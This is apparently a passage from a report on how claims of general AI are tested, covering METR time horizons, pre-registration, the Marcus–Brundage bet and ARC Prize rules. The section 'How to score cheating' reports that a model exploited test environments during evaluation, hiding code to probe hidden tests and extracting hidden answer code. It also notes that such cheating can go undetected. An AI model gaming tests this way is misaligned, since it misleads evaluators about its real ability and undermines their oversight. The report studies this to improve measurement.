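**Combining facts learned weeks apart.** In week one, the user mentions that Ines is allergic to sesame. In week four, he says that the office caterer now puts tahini, a sesame paste, in most of its sauces. In week six, he asks the system to order lunch from the caterer for his team, which includes Ines. A single search for "lunch" or "caterer" would find the note about the sauces but probably not the one about the allergy. A colleague with a good memory might notice the problem right away.

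A system can pass this test without integrated memory in two ways. If it has stored few notes, the software may put all of them into the model's input, including the two facts. Or the system may search several times, first for the members of the team and then for notes about each of them. Adding thousands of other notes prevents the first method but not the second.

**Applying a correction in a new setting.** While working on a report with the system, a user explains that the company's fiscal year starts in April. A month later, in a different project, he asks for a chart of last year's sales. If the system saved the correction as a comment on the report, it may overlook it when making the chart. If it saved the correction as a general note that it loads every time, it will pass by following an instruction. The tester should therefore include a case where the correction doesn't apply, such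 as a client whose fiscal year starts in January.

**Revising conclusions drawn from an old fact.** Ines works in Lisbon, so the system saves 10 a.m. as a good time to call her. If she moves to Singapore and the system still suggests 10 a.m., it has updated her address but not the conclusion it drew from the old one. A system that saves only the basic facts and works out the time to call each time will pass, even though its memories don't affect one another.

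The battery's voice task is hard to pass using text notes, because few written descriptions would distinguish one stranger's voice from another's. But a system would still pass if its software saved the recording and played it back to the model.

These tests can therefore expose a poor memory system, but passing them doesn't prove that a system has integrated memory. A system can give the same answers by searching a file thoroughly enough and reasoning enough about what it finds.

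Testing two groups of people can help show which items are worth using. The first group works through the six weeks and takes the final test from memory. The second group skips the six weeks and takes the test using only the first group's notes, with plenty of time to search them. If both groups do equally well on an item, good notes are enough to pass it, and a system's success on that item is no evidence of integrated memory. The useful items are those on which the first group does much better. If a system matches the first group on those items after the same amount of intervening work, the objection that it is only searching a file is much weaker.

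## Measuring how long a task a system can complete

Many skilled jobs involve tasks that take hours or days, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The best-known measure of whether AI systems can handle such work is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes a chart of the horizons of leading models. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists have used the chart to claim that AGI is close, although its tasks cover only programming and AI research.

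The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

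1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170, from recognising a shell script by its file name (3 seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours).
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and time them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
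3. Run the model about eight times on each task, and mark every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is 50%), and *β* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Some tasks are closely related, so tasks in large families count less individually. A family of 16 tasks has, in total, only four times the weight of a single unrelated task.

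A model can consistently succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve can also fit the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four. The logistic curve can't follow such a sudden drop, and it put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model solved most of the slightly longer tasks.

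### How METR calculates the interval

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the same data:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way, and for each of those tasks draw from the model's attempts.
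3. Fit the curve to the resulting data and record the horizon.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, with no change in the model. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the suite was used.

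If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for AI, the measured horizons of all models will be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. On the original suite, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the newer version, METR estimates a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. But a claim that a system has reached general intelligence is about the level of a single model, and the method measures that less reliably than the trend.

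### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap treats the human times as exact and the shape of the curve as correct. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) examines what happens without these assumptions. The analysis followed the discovery that METR's fitting program mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

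The same analysis shows how other reasonable choices would change the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
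| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model a better record on easy tasks strangely shortens its horizon by three hours. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks, so removing them makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

The drop for private tasks could indicate contamination. However, Opus 4.6 gained mainly on a few public machine-learning tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result. The adjustments for errors in the human times are very uncertain.

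All five values lie within METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The human times are least reliable for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could easily take a person anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

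ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to include this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside analysis posted on the LessWrong forum in November 2026, and found that doing so widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

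One correction lengthens the time horizons instead of shortening them. To estimate how long a task takes, METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, and on hard tasks these are likely to be the faster workers. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%.

### How far 50% is from reliable work

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected that a chart based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". METR also publishes 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The gap was larger for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

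These two values determine the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For *p* = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Since 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/*β*), with both lengths in minutes, 1/*β* is about 1.71. For *p* = 95%, the term is 1/19, so the length is 289 × (1/19)^1.71, or about 1.9 minutes.

| Success rate | Task length for Opus 4.5 | Where the figure comes from |
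|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 7 min | Extrapolation |
| 95% | about 2 min | Extrapolation |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The values in the last three rows are calculated from the curve, and nobody has measured them. The 95% figure may be too short, because METR published the two estimates before it removed the penalty that made its curves too flat. It may also be too long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. If that holds for Opus 4.5, its success rate at two minutes would be only slightly higher than at 27 minutes, and the 95% figure would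 be shorter.

METR says it doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Measuring a 95% horizon has the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds on at least 95% of one-hour tasks, a tester would need about 59 different one-hour tasks and no failures. METR has 228 tasks in total, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours.

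Fithian's result also means that people reading the chart should treat going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 as a much smaller step for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. A four-hour horizon is therefore not halfway to an eight-hour horizon in any meaningful sense.

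### Deciding whether a system meets a threshold

In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The pass rule described earlier returns "met", "not met" or "undecided" for each of three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Position of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Wholly above | Met |
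| 16 hours | On both sides | Undecided |
| One month (167 working hours) | Wholly below | Formally "not met", but the suite can't test it |

The first verdict would change to "undecided" if the uncertainty in the human times widened this interval by the 14% that ErnestScribbler found, because the interval's lower end would then fall below eight hours. The "at least" in METR's headline figure doesn't establish whether the system meets the second threshold, because the interval extends well below 16 hours.

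The third row shows a limit of the pass rule. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Resampling can't add longer tasks, so the upper end of 55 hours depends on assuming that the logistic curve keeps the same shape beyond the longest task. The data would look much the same whether the model could solve half of all month-long tasks or none of them. METR now states on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

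A proper test of a month-long threshold would need tasks both shorter and longer than a month, with measured human times. If three people each did 30 tasks of 167 hours, they would work about 15,000 hours in total. Timing people on METR's original suite took 2,529 hours.

METR has since added new tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Anyone who needs a time horizon for Astra or a later model should prefer a suite of this kind, and should check how many of its tasks are close to the threshold and how many of those have measured human times.

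### How to score cheating

How evaluators score cheating can matter more than any statistical choice. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

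METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column applies an eight-hour threshold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Eight hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Undecided |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none reported | No verdict |

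The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

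For a claim of general intelligence, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because someone who asks for a working program and gets one that only fools the tests doesn't have what they asked for. But this can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. METR believes the wording of the prompt and the task affects how often models cheat, so a tester could state the forbidden methods clearly, fix the bugs and run those tasks again. A result from honest attempts would be better than any of the three figures.

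Cheating detection is also imperfect. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. If a model cheats without being noticed, the run counts as a success. Two evaluators could therefore agree to count cheating as failure and still report very different time horizons, because one catches more of it.

The Sol evaluation was also not fully independent, because OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the teams had informally agreed to check only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

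### From software tasks to general intelligence

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A long horizon on these tasks would be evidence of general intelligence only if the system had similar ability in other fields. METR's work suggests that ability varies between fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, for science questions, competition maths and software, where a computer can easily check the answers. Across all economically valuable tasks, METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude. For example, if a model had a 16-hour horizon in programming, a horizon a thousand times shorter in another field would be about one minute.

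Easy checking matters because developers can train a model on solutions that an automatic checker accepts, as they can with synthetic puzzles. Nobody can automatically check whether a research plan was wise. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that skills harder to check may not have improved as fast.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are more direct evidence against generality than a short horizon in programming would be, although two tasks are a small sample of tasks that require judgement.

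Even within software, the tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged: a computer scores every task, none involves other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

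Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure how much tidiness matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on the tidier and messier halves. This is good evidence against the suspicion that progress is confined to the tidiest tasks, but it is a weaker answer to Witkin because a computer can score even the tasks in the messier half. METR later found that the success rate is substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

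The human times also depend on who does the work. Witkin considers METR's testers a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. The testers are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are also new to the project they work on. When Kwa and colleagues gave a few of METR's own software problems to contractors, the contractors needed between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A problem that takes the staff one hour could therefore count as a ten-hour task if contractors were timed instead.

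This makes it hard to compare METR's horizons with results from inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on how its researchers use AI, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to these two rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a fifth of the 11.3 hours that METR's standard scoring gave Sol. If OpenAI's time estimates are for researchers who know the code well, the difference in familiarity could explain the whole gap.

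Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a much larger gap. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By his calculation, METR-style projections are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, but those projections extrapolate from a different capability index. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is about four hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 27 times his Google figure and 15 times his OpenAI figure. Familiarity with the code could still explain the OpenAI gap, but probably not the Google one. His evidence shows that a benchmark horizon overstates what a system can do for an experienced employee, though by an uncertain amount.

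OpenAI's data also show that a single horizon for "AI research" would hide how much ability varies within the profession. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

METR agrees with much of this criticism. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the human times are those of newcomers, the tasks come from a few fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. The dispute about generality is therefore much more with people who cite the chart as evidence of AGI than with METR.

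### What a horizon condition can refute

A low horizon can refute a claim of general intelligence if the definition requires long tasks. On the newer suite, the original GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. It would fail a definition that requires an eight-hour horizon, even if the human times were wrong by a factor of ten. If a system's measured horizon were six hours, with an interval from three to twelve hours, the result wouldn't settle whether it met that requirement.

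The threshold has to be one that people can meet. People succeeded in only 286 (51%) of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks in METR's original suite. Some may have given up early or lacked the right expertise, but the figure suggests that a skilled professional would also have a limited horizon if METR measured it in the same way. If a condition requires 80% success on eight-hour tasks and professionals manage 50%, a system that fails it may be no less general than they are. A tester should therefore record the human success rate on the same tasks, including failed attempts, and set the requirement no higher than that.

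The harness can also cause a failure. When METR moved its tests to different software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks. The intervals overlap widely, so chance could explain the change. Even so, a system that narrowly misses a threshold should get a second attempt in a harness its developer considers suitable.

A long horizon can't establish that a system has general intelligence, even if the interval is narrow and the model never cheats. GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half hours, but it scored zero for long-term memory storage in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a model can solve each one without remembering anything from the previous one. Longer software tasks wouldn't test long-term memory either, unless they required the system to use what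 it had learned in an earlier session.

Adding other fields would make a pass more informative. A tester could require a minimum horizon in each of several fields, such as programming, accounting, legal research, event planning and teaching, with people judging the work that a computer can't score. As with the ten-ability battery, a minimum in each field is a better basis for a verdict than an average, but every field then needs enough tasks and measured human times. METR's intervals currently often extend from half the estimate to double it. At that precision, a system would need an estimated horizon of about 16 hours in each field to show that it meets an eight-hour minimum.

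## Registering the conditions before the test

An eight-hour minimum horizon is a fair condition only if the tester chose it before seeing the system's results. Once people know that a system's confidence interval starts at 8.5 hours, a supporter of the claim can argue for a threshold of eight hours and a sceptic for ten. To prevent this, the tester pre-registers the test, publishing a dated record of the hypothesis, tests, thresholds and planned analysis before anyone knows the results.

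### What pre-registration prevents

Medical researchers began registering trials because a trial that measures many outcomes will often show a benefit on at least one by chance. If a drug does nothing and a trial compares patients on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, the chance that at least one will show a benefit is 64%. Researchers who register a trial name the main outcome, the number of patients and the analysis in a public database before enrolling anyone. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials.

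In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal. Better ordinary care for the comparison patients may explain part of the drop.

Some psychology journals go further and agree to publish a study based on its plan, whatever the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of such studies confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Researchers may save this format for riskier ideas, but it is hard to believe that psychologists normally predict their results correctly 96% of the time.

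Someone defending an arrival claim has similar freedom. With three tests, two harnesses and two thresholds, there are 12 ways to report a pass. If a system that isn't AGI had an independent 5% chance of passing in each of them, it would pass in at least one 46% of the time. (The real figure would be lower, because the 12 results overlap.)

A developer can also run a benchmark privately and then "pre-register" a test that it knows its model will pass. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because a drug company can't run a whole trial quickly and in secret. Registering an AI test is therefore worth much more when the developer has never had the test items.

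Jones and Bergen pre-registered the Turing test they describe in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In two experiments, participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then judged which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants judged it to be the person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Pre-registration makes it unlikely that Jones and Bergen picked their analysis to get this result, but it doesn't show whether a five-minute chat measures general intelligence.

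### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The ten criteria that Gary Marcus applied to Astra come from his bet with Miles Brundage, dated 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms. If AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. A January 2025 copy of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gave Brundage a 17% chance.

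Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to be able to do four of the tasks and experts to be able to do two. They place another four at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They don't say which tasks belong to which group, but the order of the list fits this grouping.

| Task | Apparent human standard | What the terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers | Ordinary adult | How many films |
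| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | What counts as "reliably" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Little, but a later clarification requires *New York Times* quality, which few ordinary adults could manage |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Which games "almost any" leaves out |
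| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | How many briefs |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | How difficult the program must be |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | The best people | Who decides the calibre |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The best people | Who decides the calibre |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The best people | How to judge a discovery that may take decades to prove its worth |
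| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | The best people | A limit on background reading, still marked "TBA" |

In the bet between Marcus and Brundage, a system can miss only two tasks, so it must complete at least two of the four hardest. Success would be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage agree. But almost any well-educated adult would fail, so failure can't refute a claim that a system matches ordinary people. The bet predates the "well-educated adult" definition by about ten months and sets a much higher bar, so Roytburg can't be right to present the list of tasks as a way of making that definition tangible.

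The bet is still open, and its judges haven't ruled on Astra. Marcus is the only party to the bet who has assessed it. Diario TI reports his estimate that Astra might meet one or two of the criteria but doesn't identify which. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI by this standard, but the trial he described involved the older GPT-5.6 and a task that isn't on the list. The model moved his iTunes playlists to Spotify while he supervised it for three hours.

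Readers quickly noticed gaps in the terms. One commented under Marcus and Brundage's post that the bet doesn't require repeated success, so a single fluke might count. The concern is justified, because a system that writes a clean legal brief only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one clean brief in ten attempts. Another pointed out that 10,000 lines of code can hold far more logic in one programming language than in another.

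Marcus and Brundage leave such questions to a panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement. The judges have broad discretion and can take months to decide. As a guide, each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Discretion helps when something unforeseen happens, but it also lets the judges set the standard after seeing the work. They could reduce this risk by publishing the number of trials and the pass mark for each task before the end of 2027.

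The mathematics task now has such a rule, added after outside criticism. The system must convert the proofs in all 20 papers. That may be too strict, since a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time.

### Metaculus's criteria for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the stronger term for the same kind of test. It required a single system to do four things:

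- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

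*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the format of the 2018 final of the Loebner Prize, which no longer exists. Four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes per round, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. Even a perfect imitation could fail, because judges who can't tell the difference will guess. If each judge guesses once, the program has a 69% chance of fooling at least two.

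Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, as "Ambiguous", probably because the prize had ended. The broader question is more robust because it calls for a test of the same type, but someone still has to decide which tests are equivalent.

The SAT criterion has also become outdated. Its early wording required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has very probably seen more than that, so on a literal reading no leading model could qualify, however good it is at mathematics.

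In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met three of the four criteria and only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system to meet all four criteria. GPT-3 is also a doubtful example, since OpenAI's 2020 paper reported that it scored 77.7% on Winogrande, the robust version that Metaculus mentions. These problems are probably minor, because a newer model could presumably do both written tests. The Turing test claim is harder to accept. If Mollick was referring to the experiments by Jones and Bergen, their conversations lasted five minutes, a fifth as long as a Loebner round.

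The early terms also allowed a "confident credible statement by its developers" to settle the question without a demonstration. In a dispute, the question's author and two experts of his choice would vote. A company could therefore settle the question with an announcement, which a test is supposed to prevent.

### Ng's test with no fixed questions

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, proposes a test in which the task is kept secret beforehand, unlike a published list. A judge designs several days of work for a computer or a skilled professional. The test subject gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. For example, it might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with continuing feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

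Ng's test measures learning on the job, and a developer can't train on a task that the judge hasn't invented yet. But Ng doesn't specify the number of judges, tasks or trials, or a rule for deciding when two performances are equally good. Success in one job also can't show generality. A system that matches skilled people in 70% of occupations has a 70% chance of passing a test on one occupation drawn at random, but only about a 3% chance of passing on all of ten drawn at random. Anyone who runs the test should therefore register the number of occupations, which matters at least as much as the quality of the judge.

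### The OpenAI–Microsoft expert panel

The best-known contractual test of AGI has largely disappeared. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows its wording from 2019. The reported terms of a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could check profits already earned, but deciding whether a system is "able to generate" them requires a forecast. A very profitable narrow product could also meet the test.

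Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the independent expert panel verified a declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't include a definition of AGI, a method for verifying it or the names of any panel members. The panel would have no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI could avoid a negative ruling by never formally declaring it.

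In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. They amended the agreement two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

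Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, which is probably right about the payments. It is less clear what happened to the October provision on research methods, because the April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. The companies have published no ruling by the panel, and Brockman's remarks in September were not a formal declaration for it to verify.

### How ARC Prize changed its rules

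ARC Prize publishes more of its rules than any of these parties, but it has still found them hard to keep to. In April 2026, soon after launching ARC-AGI-3, it changed the human baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize gave a sensible reason for each change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from finishing in the minimum number of actions, so a baseline set by the second-best player partly reflected luck. Under the old maximum, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't score 100%. ARC Prize reported that the changes together raised human and AI scores by only 0.5 percentage points.

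The change had a small effect because AI scores were close to zero at the time, and a system that can't finish levels gains little from an easier baseline. It matters most for systems that finish levels a little less efficiently than people. Suppose the second-best player needs 16 actions on a level and the median player needs 20. A system that takes 25 would score 41% under the old rule and 64% under the new one.

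ARC Prize made the change openly and about five months before Astra's results, so it can't have been a response to them. But it had seen nearly a million scorecards from the public games. If researchers changed a rule like this in a pre-registered study, they would report results under both the old and new rules. ARC Prize could do the same with little extra work, because the action counts are already recorded.

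The spending limit in ARC Prize's policy is a clearer failure. The policy allows $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs exceeded that, with listed costs of $17,332 to $49,791. Neither the policy nor the Astra announcement explains the difference, and the limit was still in the policy in late November. A possible explanation is that ARC Prize spent much less than the listed amounts, since it reports costs at retail prices but accepts free computing from AI companies.

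If ARC Prize had enforced its spending limit, Astra would have had no complete score, because even the cheapest run cost 73% more than the limit. Higher spending may be reasonable for an important model, but a reader can't know whether ARC Prize would make the same exception for a system from a smaller company. ARC Prize could solve this by stating the exception explicitly, with a reason and a new limit.

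ARC Prize's statements on AGI are harder to turn into a rule. Alongside its human data, ARC Prize wrote, "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and added, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It also holds that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". These statements are consistent if matching people on these games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI.

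ARC Prize has named results that count against AGI but none that would lead it to conclude that a system is AGI. Chollet came closest to naming one in December 2024, when he said that AGI will be here once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No test can confirm that a system meets this condition, because someone might find such a task tomorrow. ARC Prize could make the condition testable by setting a limit, for example that a team of designers with a fixed budget finds no such task in 12 months of searching.

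ARC Prize is considering topics for future benchmarks that include recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) and open-ended innovation. Ordinary people are not obviously good at either. Both abilities may be worth measuring, but requiring them for AGI would demand more than learning like a human.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Forrester calls moving the goalposts the biggest mistake that independent parties keep making. Its main example is Marcus's switch from the well-educated-adult definition to the ten tasks in his bet.

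He agreed to the ten tasks 20 months before Astra came out, so he did not invent a harder test in response to it. Still, he had two published standards and chose between them after the launch, a freedom that pre-registration removes. Astra has no published score under the definition, so nobody can say whether the choice affected his verdict. ARC Prize has a better answer to the same charge, because in September it repeated what it had said in March about saturation.

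Companies can also lower the standard. Ng complains that businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters usually justify the promise with a much lower standard than the public has in mind. When Huang made his claim in September, he didn't mention the standard he had set in March. In each case, readers can check whether the standard changed by comparing dated statements. Replacing a saturated test with a new one is fair if the definition stays the same and the new test also compares the system with ordinary people.

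### Why registered conditions go out of date

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, so a registration that names one benchmark may be useless by the time anyone applies it. A tester can instead register the ability, the rules for writing items and a reserve set to use if the first set saturates. The reserve set needs its own human baseline. At ARC Prize's rate of about $13 per attempted game, having ten people attempt each of 55 new games would cost about $7,000 in fees, not counting bonuses or the cost of designing the games.

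Publishing a target also invites developers to train for it. Ng thinks AI teams tune their models to published test sets at least indirectly. The tester can keep the items secret and publish only the pass rule and a commitment hash, which can later prove that nobody changed the items. But outsiders can't find faulty items until the tester releases them. If a judge invents the tasks after the developer has frozen the system, as in Ng's test, people also have to do each new task, because nobody knows yet how hard it is.

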